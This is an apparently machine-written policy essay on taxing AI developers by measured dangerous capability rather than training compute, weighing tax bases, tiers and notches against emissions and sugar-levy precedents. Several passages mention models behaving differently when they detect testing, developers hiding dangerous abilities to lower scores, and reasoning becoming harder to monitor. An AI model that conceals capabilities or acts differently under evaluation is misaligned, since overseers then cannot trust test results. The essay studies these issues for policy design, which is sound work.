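# Taxing AI models by measured dangerous capability instead of training compute

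## What a levy on dangerous AI capabilities would be

A capability levy is a compulsory charge on AI developers based on how much serious harm their models could do or help others do. The amount depends on a model's test score or the risk tier an assessor assigns it. A developer would pay more for a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon than for one that could not, regardless of what either cost to train. The levy is a kind of corrective tax, which makes people pay for the harm or risk they impose on others. As of December 2026, no government appears to charge a capability levy, and no bill appears to propose one.

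### Corrective taxes and their bases

A driver pays for petrol but not for the harm its exhaust does to other people. Suppose each litre does 30 cents of damage to their health (the figure is invented). If a trip is worth 20 cents a litre more to the driver than the pump price, the driver will take it, even though it leaves people as a whole 10 cents a litre worse off. A duty of 30 cents a litre would stop that trip but not those worth more than the pump price and the duty combined. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, whose 1920 account of the argument used factory smoke as an example (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). The revenue is a side effect, since the duty would improve drivers' choices whatever the government did with the money.

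The government charges the duty on litres of petrol, though, not on the damage, which nobody measures. Litres are the tax base, meaning the quantity that is taxed. Pumps already count them, and burning more petrol generally produces more exhaust. But litres track the harm only roughly, because a litre burned in a crowded street hurts more people than one burned on an empty road, and the duty is the same. Faivre and Cen make this point about water. A gallon drawn in a dry region harms the neighbours more than a gallon drawn in a wet one, so a flat tax per gallon misprices both. They want a corrective tax to have a base that records can verify and that tracks the harm or its closest measurable proxy. Taxpayers should also still be able to reduce it, because otherwise the tax changes nobody's behaviour.

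The case for applying any of this to AI is that, as *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) puts it, "while the rewards from powerful models are private, the harms are socialized". Eyal and Arbel want tax policy to help close what they see as a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what they can do safely. This argument leaves open what the tax should measure.

### The usual answer: training compute

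A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A training-compute tax multiplies that total by a rate. At a hypothetical rate of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a developer whose training run used 10²⁶ FLOP would owe $100 million. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper mainly about wasteful computing, lists a tax on each company's FLOP use among the possible Pigouvian taxes on AI, along with taxes on data-centre electricity and carbon emissions.

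Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, which opposes a compute tax, sorts its supporters into two camps. One expects mass job losses and hopes to slow them by making computation more expensive. The other wants a replacement for the revenue governments now raise by taxing human labour. Neither camp's main aim is to tax AI according to how dangerous it is.

Compute is an attractive proxy for danger because cloud providers already measure it. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, points out that they track use down to the hour on each processor, whereas regulating what models can do involves subjective judgement. Christoph also grants that "compute is not harm". Two developers can use the same number of operations to train models that differ greatly in danger, and better training methods keep getting more ability out of each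 operation, so compute may track danger well one year and badly the next.

### How developers test for danger now

The alternative is to test the model itself. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help with, seriously harmful things such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design for the biological case. Testers ask novices to simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much access raises the success rate. If 5 novices in 100 managed the steps unaided and 20 in 100 managed them with the model (again invented numbers), the model would have added 15 percentage points.

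The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. This is a more serious problem for a tax than for research, because the developer would pay less tax as a result.

Companies already sort models by measured dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, counts twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. When METR first compared such policies in 2024, every policy it studied used capability thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or AI systems that copy themselves or automate AI research. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines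 a capability threshold as a predefined capability at which a developer needs additional safety measures. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 as an "ASL-3" model, the third of its AI Safety Levels.

A levy could use this system and set a tax rate for each band. But companies wrote the bands to decide on their own safeguards, and people argue about the placements even though no tax depends on them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the ASL-3 release but judged that Anthropic's process was breaking down and could not be relied on to get the next big model right.

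### Four things a levy could count

Training compute is one possible tax base. Another is a general capability score, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's November 2025 model, Gemini 3 Pro, a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considered using that index or training loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text) to set common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits, like a tax, require a choice of what to measure.

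A general capability score at least measures ability, but it is less clear that it can support a tax rate per point. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps, in the way that each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. If so, a fixed charge per point would not tax ability at a constant rate, because a point near the top of the scale may represent far more or far less ability than a point near the bottom. The score also rises when a model improves at skills that pose little danger, such as tax law.

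The third candidate is scores on dangerous tasks, which don't cover tax law. These scores are meant to measure the hazardous things a model could do with its safeguards removed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats capability as an imperfect stand-in for risk that is easier to evaluate, which is the main argument for using it.

The fourth is residual risk, the expected harm that remains after accounting for safeguards and limits on access. After a meeting on risk tiers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) reported that tiers should reflect not only capability but also how it becomes a threat in use, including how skilled the users are and where the model is used. Residual risk fits Pigou's reasoning best because it estimates the harm itself, but it is also the hardest to check from outside. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's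 risk report of February 2026, METR put more than two dozen questions to the company, and the risk report relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see, such as internal test suites. A tax assessor would need at least that much access, from a company with money at stake.

The choice matters because the four bases can rank the same models differently. In a hypothetical example, anyone can download Model A, while only vetted customers can use Model B, which has strong safeguards.

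| Base | Model A | Model B | Who owes more, at a proportional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | A, four times as much |
| General capability score | 150 | 150 | Neither |
| Success on dangerous tasks, safeguards off | 20% | 60% | B, three times as much |
| Expected yearly harm after safeguards | $50 million | $10 million | A, five times as much |

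An official could verify the first row from cloud bills. The last row requires a forecast of who would try to misuse each model and how often they would succeed. Broadly, the closer a tax base is to the harm, the more judgement it takes to set the number. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

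### Where the idea stands

The fullest catalogue of AI taxes includes none that depends on a model's assessed capability. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey published in October for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists 34 options at local, state and federal level. Ten fall on data centres. Others fall on chips, data, company revenue, robotaxis, layoffs or the tokens (fragments of text) that models process, and the last five are general reforms such as a wealth tax. The omission makes sense because Ramzanali wants taxes to raise revenue, ensure fair shares, protect jobs and communities, and check concentrated power. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) criticises AI safety research for dwelling on capability risks and neglecting economic ones, but writers on AI taxes mostly focus on economic risks and neglect capability risks.

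Faivre and Cen come closer, counting catastrophic risk among the costs that AI developers impose on others. They argue that some of this cost arises even without a catastrophe, through fear and what society spends in response. Developers do not weigh these costs when they decide to scale up or release a model. But Faivre and Cen call capability, probability and expected harm "inherently speculative" in this area, so for the dangers of large models they suggest excess-profit or windfall taxes, which reach the firms that gain most. They concede that such a tax does not distinguish good uses from bad or put a price on the particular harm, so a developer gains nothing from making a safer model. They reject thresholds based on compute or parameters as brittle and easy to restructure around.

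They also discuss something like the reverse of a capability levy, a tax reduction for firms whose systems do well on safety, fairness or privacy benchmarks. They worry that firms would learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk much. A levy on dangerous capability would create a similar incentive to game the test, except that developers would want their models to do badly.

Christoph comes closest to proposing such a levy directly. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and auction tradable permits for it. Independent evaluations would then set a risk multiplier, which stronger safeguards and lower misuse risk would reduce. Christoph gives no scale for the multiplier, but if two developers planned the same run of 10²⁶ operations and had multipliers of 0.5 and 2, they would need permits for 0.5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶. This scheme combines the first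 and fourth bases. It still depends on the subjective judgement for which Christoph faults capability rules, because setting the multiplier requires it, and that judgement could make a fourfold difference in cost, as in this example.

*AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity* (Vincent, 2026) would use measured capability to set a tax rate, but to address a different harm. It assumes that a highly capable model owes much of its value to writing, code and other data that the public made. In its toy example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rents and the law presumes that half of it came from common data. The taxable amount is then $5 billion, falling to $2.5 billion if the company can show that half of the relevant data was licensed. The tax does not depend on how dangerous the model is, so a developer with fully licensed data would owe almost nothing on a model that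 could design a pathogen.

The idea of charging for the risk itself goes back at least to *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares proposed that AI companies pay premiums in proportion to the chance that they destroy the world. Because insurance can't compensate anyone after an event that kills everyone, the companies would pay every person they put at risk in advance. Soares multiplies the probability by the value of humanity's whole future, and expected the resulting premiums to make reckless development unaffordable. In practice, this is closer to a ban than to a tax that companies would pay while continuing development.

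In the discussion under *Apocalypse insurance*, one reader estimated that the AI industry would owe about $100 billion a year. He or she started from a forecast of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its economic output and spread the cost over 77 years. With a 10% chance, which Soares cites as a common figure among people who work on the problem, the same calculation gives roughly $2.6 trillion a year. Another reader asked who would assess the damages and worried about the discretion this would give lawmakers. Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said his point had been the principle. Dangerous-capability evaluations are an attempt to supply the missing measurement, though they measure what a model can do, not the probability of disaster.

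A commenter on *Data Taxation* (2023), a proposal to slow AI by taxing training data, questioned whether a tax was the right tool. The commenter observed that corrective taxes are most appealing when there are billions of scattered polluters, while perhaps twenty firms at most were meaningfully advancing AI. A regulator could deal with so few firms individually. But the small number also makes a capability levy more practical. No government could test the exhaust of every car on every trip, but it could plausibly examine a few dozen AI models a year, as the levy would require. How well the levy would work is uncertain, because none is in operation and much of the evidence has to come by analogy from charges on other measured harms, such as emissions. The analogy is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a smokestack, may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

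## How closely compute, training loss and test scores follow the risk

The main argument for a capability levy rests on two claims. The first is that a corrective tax does more good the more closely its base follows the harm, and economists have proved a version of this. The second is that test scores follow the danger of an AI model more closely than training compute does. Nobody seems to have checked this directly, though figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are relevant.

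### What a loose tax base costs

*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to measure how much welfare is lost by taxing an imperfect proxy for harm. The method is to regress the true harm from each product in a set on the tax base. The R-squared is the share of the variation in harm that the base accounts for. Under certain conditions, it is also the share of the ideal tax's welfare gain that the best tax on the imperfect base achieves.

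Suppose, for example, that each customer of an AI model imposes $10 of expected harm on other people, but the developer pays a levy of only $6 per customer. The developer will still take on customers who are worth between $6 and $10 to it, and each of them leaves people as a whole worse off, by $2 on average. If the levy were only $2, there would be twice as many of these customers and the average loss would be $4, so the total loss would be four times as large. Overcharging is wasteful in the same way, because the developer turns away customers who are worth more than the harm they cause.

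The waste grows with the square of the gap between the charge and the harm. Ordinary regression finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps, so that line is also the best tax schedule for a given base. A flat charge leaves all of the variation in harm as gaps, a compute tax leaves the part that compute cannot explain, and an ideal tax leaves none. R-squared is therefore the share of the waste left by the best flat charge that a tax removes. It does not measure the gain over having no tax, since even a flat charge does some good.

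This reasoning holds only if all developers respond equally to a dollar of tax and in proportion to its size, the government sets the rate at the regression line, and the relation between the base and the harm stays the same once the tax exists. The last condition is the most likely to fail for AI.

With a single tax base, the R-squared is the square of the base's correlation with risk. If training compute had a correlation of 0.6 with risk, a compute tax would capture 0.6², or 36%, of the available gain. The share captured by a tax on test scores depends on the test's validity and reliability. Validity here means the correlation between risk and the score a model would get if the test had no noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in actual scores that reflects real differences between models. A test with a validity of 0.85 and a reliability of 0.8 would capture 0.85² × 0.8, or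 about 58%. At that validity, a test would beat compute if its reliability was above about 0.5.

All of these inputs are guesses, and the comparison is sensitive to them:

| Correlation of compute with risk | Share of the gain from a compute tax | Reliability a test needs to beat it, if validity is 0.85 | Reliability needed if validity is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
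| 0.8 | 64% | 0.89 | No test can |

So a fairly noisy test can still be a better basis for the tax than compute, but a test of the wrong thing may be worse, however precise it is. A government could also base the tax on both measures. If the correlation between compute and the test score were 0.5, the best combined tax in the main example would capture about 64%, a little more than a tax on the test score alone.

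Because the gaps are squared, the most dangerous models largely determine the result. Suppose nine models each have an expected harm of between $5 million and $15 million, and a tenth has one of $500 million. The R-squared then depends almost entirely on whether the tax base singles out the tenth model. A test that reliably identifies the exceptional model could therefore support a very good tax, even if it cannot rank the ordinary ones. Dangerous-capability evaluations might be good at this, since they are designed to find models that can do something unusually harmful.

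Nobody can run the regression for AI, because it requires each model's true expected harm, and the harms that matter most are catastrophes that haven't happened. The available evidence is about how well compute and training loss follow general ability, which is an easier question.

### The case for compute, and what has happened to it

Governments first singled out powerful models by their training compute. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, since revoked by President Trump, that required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk.

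Heim and Koessler defended this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute is easy to count. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so an official mostly needs to know how many chips ran and for how long. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a cloud company can confirm it without learning how the model works. Heim and Koessler also thought a compute-based measure would be hard to evade, because a developer who used less compute would generally end up with a weaker and less risky model.

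All of this would appeal to a tax collector, since a company would struggle to dispute the number of operations on its own cloud bill. But Heim and Koessler recommended using compute only to decide which models deserve scrutiny. They called it a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. They wanted more precise measures, such as capability evaluations, to help decide which safeguards a model needs.

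A tax on training compute needs a more precise count than a threshold does. There was no standard method of counting training compute in 2024, and Heim and Koessler considered the details unimportant because the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a threshold, but under a tax proportional to compute, two defensible counts that differ by 20% produce bills that differ by 20%.

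Using compute to select which models to tax also weakens its correlation with risk among those models, making it less useful for grading them. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 across all models, but the levy applies only to large ones, whose compute varies half as much. If nothing else changes, the correlation among the taxed models falls to about 0.35, and the share of the gain falls from 36% to 12%. Test scores would also lose some of their correlation with risk.

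Even before 2026, models could clearly become more capable without much more compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning, one of the main methods, usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run. Under a compute tax, a developer could therefore have added about 1% to its bill for a gain that would otherwise have multiplied the bill at least fivefold.

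*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that training loss changes fairly smoothly with compute, but what models can do in practice does not. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark until performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10²² operations, though some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring method. The article also cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match today's model in three years with one-sixteenth of the compute, and would pay one-sixteenth of the tax.

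Evidence from 2026 gives more reason to doubt that compute tracks risk. Kaplan's December article on pacing AI development came with data that the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. Kaplan wrote that capabilities had grown mainly because of algorithmic progress. A developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. California and New York use that threshold to define which frontier models their safety laws cover, and Anthropic has been asking since June for a lower threshold of 10²⁵.

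A government could raise the tax per operation every year to keep up with better algorithms. This would correct for the progress that all developers share, but not for one developer having better algorithms than another, and the R-squared result concerns differences between models.

机器之心 notes that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training. A tax on all of a company's computing would cover this spending, but it would tax AI research in general, without distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones.

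### Training loss

Pretraining loss seems to avoid the problem that better algorithms pose for compute, because it measures the result of training instead of the resources used. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same thing in different units. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely fragments.

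In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures as a start. The proposal concerns limits, so applying it to a tax is an analogy. According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki favors loss because it captures a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as easily as benchmarks do, may give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for, and is available before the riskier later stages of training.

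Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by practising tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. The figures that 机器之心 reproduces illustrate this well. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
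| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss differently, so the two companies' loss figures are not comparable.)

A tax on training loss would have been almost the same for GPT-4o and o3, although their capability scores differ by 22 points. It would have been highest for GPT-4.5, which is less capable than o3. Across four OpenAI models, including these three, loss explains less than 1% of the variation in capability scores.

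Kaplan chose these examples to make a case, though, and loss follows capability more closely in the wider data. 机器之心 gives the loss and capability score of ten Anthropic models. These are the three Sonnets and seven models from 2026, three of them unreleased. Across all ten, loss explains about 95% of the variation in capability scores. Without the Sonnets it still explains about 90%. Ten models from one company, all improving over time, are weak evidence. Still, loss seems to follow general ability closely when a developer's later training advances in step with its pretraining, and to stop following it when reinforcement learning advances much faster. A tax has to compare developers that differ in how fast their reinforcement learning advances relative to their pretraining.

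Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though a change in how OpenAI's models split up text may affect the comparison. But between the same two models, the score on Epoch AI's public index rose from 125.8 to 152.0.

The relationship has since changed again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to 机器之心's account of the analysis, the general capability index did not speed up as much. A tax rate per unit of loss based on the earlier years would have been badly wrong by the end of 2026.

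Comparing loss across companies looks like an easier problem. Loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits it into tokens, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset without much trouble. They support limits on perplexity but consider them incomplete, because further training may already be enough to turn current pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

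A tax on loss might also make models more dangerous. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic put four recent models through the same automated audit for misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. A tax on loss would presumably charge the most for the model that did best in the audit. Kaplan concedes that this evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. But OpenAI has found that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

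### From general ability to danger

A general capability index avoids the main problem with loss because testers apply it to the finished model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes how the index combines many benchmarks by item response theory, a method that also underlies many school examinations. The method assumes that each model has one ability, C, and each benchmark one difficulty, D. In its simplest form, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

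1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should then score about 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140, and about 27% on one of difficulty 160. A computer searches for the values of C, D and *a* that best fit all the known results at once. Because easy and hard benchmarks end up on one scale, researchers can compare two models that never took the same tests.

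The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales all other scores from those two. Scores also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, a companion page to the explainer, warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. For example, o3 is about 22 points ahead of GPT-4o on Anthropic's version, but about 18 ahead of the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o on the public one. If developers were taxed on each point, they would have a financial reason to dispute the choice of benchmarks.

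The best argument for taxing general ability is that many dangerous abilities are general abilities put to bad use. A model that is excellent at finding and fixing software bugs has most of the skills a good hacker needs. I would be surprised by a low correlation between general ability and danger across all the models in Epoch's list, which range from small ones that can barely write code to the leading models of late 2025.

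But a levy would mostly compare leading models with one another, and the ten best in that list are within about seven points. Among models this close, danger depends more on things that the index leaves out. One is unusual strength in a particular field. If the formula predicts that a model will get 40% on a test of practical virology and it gets 70%, the extra 30 points count as error, though they would matter most for a levy on danger. Another is how a model tends to behave. Fable 5.2 has a higher capability score than Opus 5.5 but did better in Anthropic's audit. The index also leaves out who can use a model. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp score 144.9 and 144.7, but only DeepSeek's model is available for anyone to download.

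Tests of dangerous tasks should have higher validity because they measure virology skill directly, but how much higher is unknown. The 0.85 in the example would be too high if success in a simulated attack only weakly predicts success in a real one.

### Sweden's charge on measured emissions

Sweden faced a similar choice over air pollution. It taxes sulphur according to how much the fuel contains, which works because burning the fuel releases most of it. But nitrogen oxides form partly from nitrogen in the air, and the amount depends on flame temperature, air supply and the plant's equipment. Two plants can burn the same fuel and emit very different amounts, so a fuel tax would not match their emissions and would give neither a reason to burn more cleanly.

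In 1992 Sweden began to charge large combustion plants for the nitrogen oxides they emit. According to the OECD's *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge*, the incentive to cut emissions was strong because Sweden combined a high rate with mandatory continuous monitoring. The rate is now 50 kronor per kilogram. A plant without approved measurements pays as if it emitted 250 milligrams per megajoule of fuel. If it burned 90 million megajoules a year, it would owe about 1.1 million kronor, but only 450,000 if a monitor showed that it emitted 100 milligrams per megajoule. Sweden returns the revenue to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce, so the cleaner ones get back more than they pay.

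The OECD notes that monitoring emissions was so expensive that it was economical to include only large plants in Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge. verksamt.se's *Charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides* gives the current threshold as 25 gigawatt hours a year. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency regulates the instruments and requires comparison measurements. It can also audit a plant's declaration and correct measurement errors up to six years later.

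The nitrogen oxides charge is a good precedent for paying to measure an output when the inputs predict it badly. It also suggests limiting the charge to a few large sources, which would suit frontier AI. It is a weaker precedent for the measurement itself, because a dangerous-capability score is an estimate of what a model could help someone do in the future, while nitrogen oxides are a physical quantity that has already been emitted and for which two instruments can give the same reading.

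### When developers respond to the tax

The R-squared calculation treats the relation between the tax base and harm as fixed. But developers will try to reduce whatever the government taxes, and the cheapest way to do so may not reduce the danger. A correlation measured before the tax could then greatly overstate how closely the base follows harm afterward. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to influence it.

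*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) contains a simple model of the problem. A person's score is the quality that the decision-maker cares about plus an amount of gaming, which grows with the stakes and varies from person to person. If everyone gamed equally, the decision-maker could subtract a constant and lose no information, so the harm comes from differences in gaming. To use invented numbers, suppose the true quality has a variance of 1 and differences in gaming add 0.25 at the current tax rate. The R-squared between score and quality is then 1 / 1.25, or 80%. Doubling the rate doubles everyone's gaming and quadruples its variance to 1, so the R-squared falls to 50%. The paper concludes that the decision-maker should commit to reacting less strongly to the data than an ordinary regression would imply, which for a levy means a lower rate per point.

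Some measures are easier to distort than others. Larsen and colleagues note that a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. An auditor would catch that, but subtler changes, such as a different training objective, might not count as cheating. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's explanation that loss is especially vulnerable because customers aren't paying for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making it look worse. To lower a general capability score, a developer must either sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

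By this reasoning, some scores on dangerous tasks would stay more reliable under the tax than others. Customers pay for programming skill, so a developer would be reluctant to give up the related skill at hacking. Very few customers pay for help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer could lower that score with little loss of sales, either by removing the ability or by hiding it.

In the earlier example, a tax on test scores captured 58% of the ideal tax's gain, and a tax on compute captured 36%. If differences in how much developers game the test added 60% to the variance of the scores, reliability would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the test's advantage would almost disappear. Compute's correlation with risk would probably fall too, because a compute tax rewards developers for finding algorithms that produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. Even without such a tax, Anthropic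 was already building frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

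## From test scores to tiers and rates

To tax AI models by their test scores, a government would have to choose which harms to count, run the tests, combine the results, place each model in a tier and apply a rate. Each step would affect who pays and what developers do to pay less.

### Choosing the harms and the tests

The choice of harms matters because a levy gives developers no reason to reduce a danger it leaves out. Besides biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, company assessments typically cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control of it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that EU law also counts infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm as catastrophic risks. A short list probably suits a levy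 better, because testers have some idea how to measure help with a cyberattack but would find it much harder to test how far a model will lead to rights violations.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of test. The cheapest compares a new model's benchmark results with those of an older model that testers have already assessed. A bottleneck test checks whether the model has a particular skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. The third, a threat simulation, is the novice trial run with and without the model.

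An assessor could start with the cheap comparison and stop once the result was clear. If a new model did consistently worse on biology benchmarks than one already in the lowest tier, it could join that tier without a costly trial. But a comparison only ranks models, and to charge a rate that rises smoothly with danger, the government needs to measure how large the danger is, such as how much more often attackers succeed. Of the three methods, only a threat simulation comes close to providing that measurement.

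### Adding up the scores or taking the worst

Suppose a model has a score from 0 to 100 for each of three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The assessor could add the scores together or use only the highest.

Adding a model's scores across domains is closer to the logic of a corrective tax, because harm from cyberattacks comes on top of any harm from biological weapons. But ten points in biology may be far worse than ten points in hacking, so the government would have to convert each score into expected harm in dollars before adding them.

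Taxing a model on its worst score requires less information, though someone still has to decide that a 60 in biology is about as bad as a 60 in hacking. Company safety policies work roughly this way, calling for more safeguards when a model reaches the threshold for any one danger. But under such a tax, a model with 70 in hacking could go from 20 to 69 in biology without its developer owing anything more.

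### A schedule with three tiers

A hypothetical schedule sets the tax by a model's worst score. If that score is below 40, the model is in tier 1 and its developer owes nothing. From 40 up to 70, the model is in tier 2 and the developer owes $20 million a year. At 70 or above, the model is in tier 3 and the developer owes $200 million a year. The table applies this schedule and two smooth alternatives to three hypothetical developers with one model each.

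| Developer | Biology | Hacking | Loss of control | Three tiers | $4 million per point of the worst score above 40 | $2 million per point of the total above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 35 | 25 | 20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Birch | 45 | 69 | 50 | $20 million | $116 million | $168 million |
| Cedar | 25 | 71 | 20 | $200 million | $124 million | $72 million |

Although the models are the same in each case, Cedar's tax is ten times Birch's under the tiers, about equal to Birch's under a smooth charge on the worst score, and less than half of Birch's under a charge on the total.

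The boundary at 70 is a notch, a point where a small change in the tax base causes a jump in the tax due. Suppose a developer earns an extra $10 million a year in profit for each point on its worst score. Cedar would give up $20 million by weakening its model from 71 to 69, but would save $180 million in tax. A developer would have to score about 88 before it was better off than one just below 70, so no developer would choose a score in between.

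Cedar's two-point cut could be wasteful. If each point really adds $4 million of harm a year, the cut prevents $8 million of harm but costs $20 million. If Birch could cut its score from 69 to 60 for $10 million, it would prevent $36 million of harm but save nothing in tax. A notch also makes the tax bill very sensitive to small errors in the test.

Income taxes avoid this by applying the higher rate only to the income above each boundary. A levy could likewise charge $1 million for each point between 40 and 70 and $12 million for each point above 70. Birch would owe $29 million and Cedar $42 million. But a charge per point requires a scale with equal steps, which Lewis finds that AI capability scales lack. With tiers, the test only has to show which side of a line a model is on. I think that is the best argument for tiers. A government that accepts it could still reduce the waste by using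 more tiers with smaller jumps between them.

All three schedules charge the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. Misuse probably grows with use, so the tier could set a rate per unit of use. Revenue is the easiest measure of use, but a developer that gives its model away has none, even though anyone can misuse the model. Some dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, may not depend on sales. A fixed charge plus a rate on use would cover both kinds of danger better than either alone.

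### What companies do at a notch

The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers precisely manipulated their cars' fuel-economy ratings to just qualify for a lower tax, and did the same around the cut-offs for mandatory fuel-economy labels. A levy on test scores would create the same incentive if developers could predict their scores well enough.

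The UK's tax on sugary drinks, announced in March 2016 and in effect from April 2018, has had larger effects. Manufacturers and importers paid 24p a litre on drinks with more than 8 g of sugar per 100 ml, 18p on those with 5 to 8 g, and nothing on those with less than 5 g. The government intended the tax to make manufacturers change their recipes. Its design is similar to a capability levy with three tiers and a rate on use.

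Many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks in response to the UK soft drinks levy. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, used about 210,000 observations of drinks on supermarket websites. Before the announcement, 51.7% of the drinks that the levy could apply to had more than 5 g of sugar. By February 2019 only 15.4% did, which was 33.8 percentage points lower than the earlier trend would have predicted. More than half of that gap had appeared 50 days before any tax was due, so the two years' notice accounted for much of the change. Exempt drinks, such as fruit juice, changed far less.

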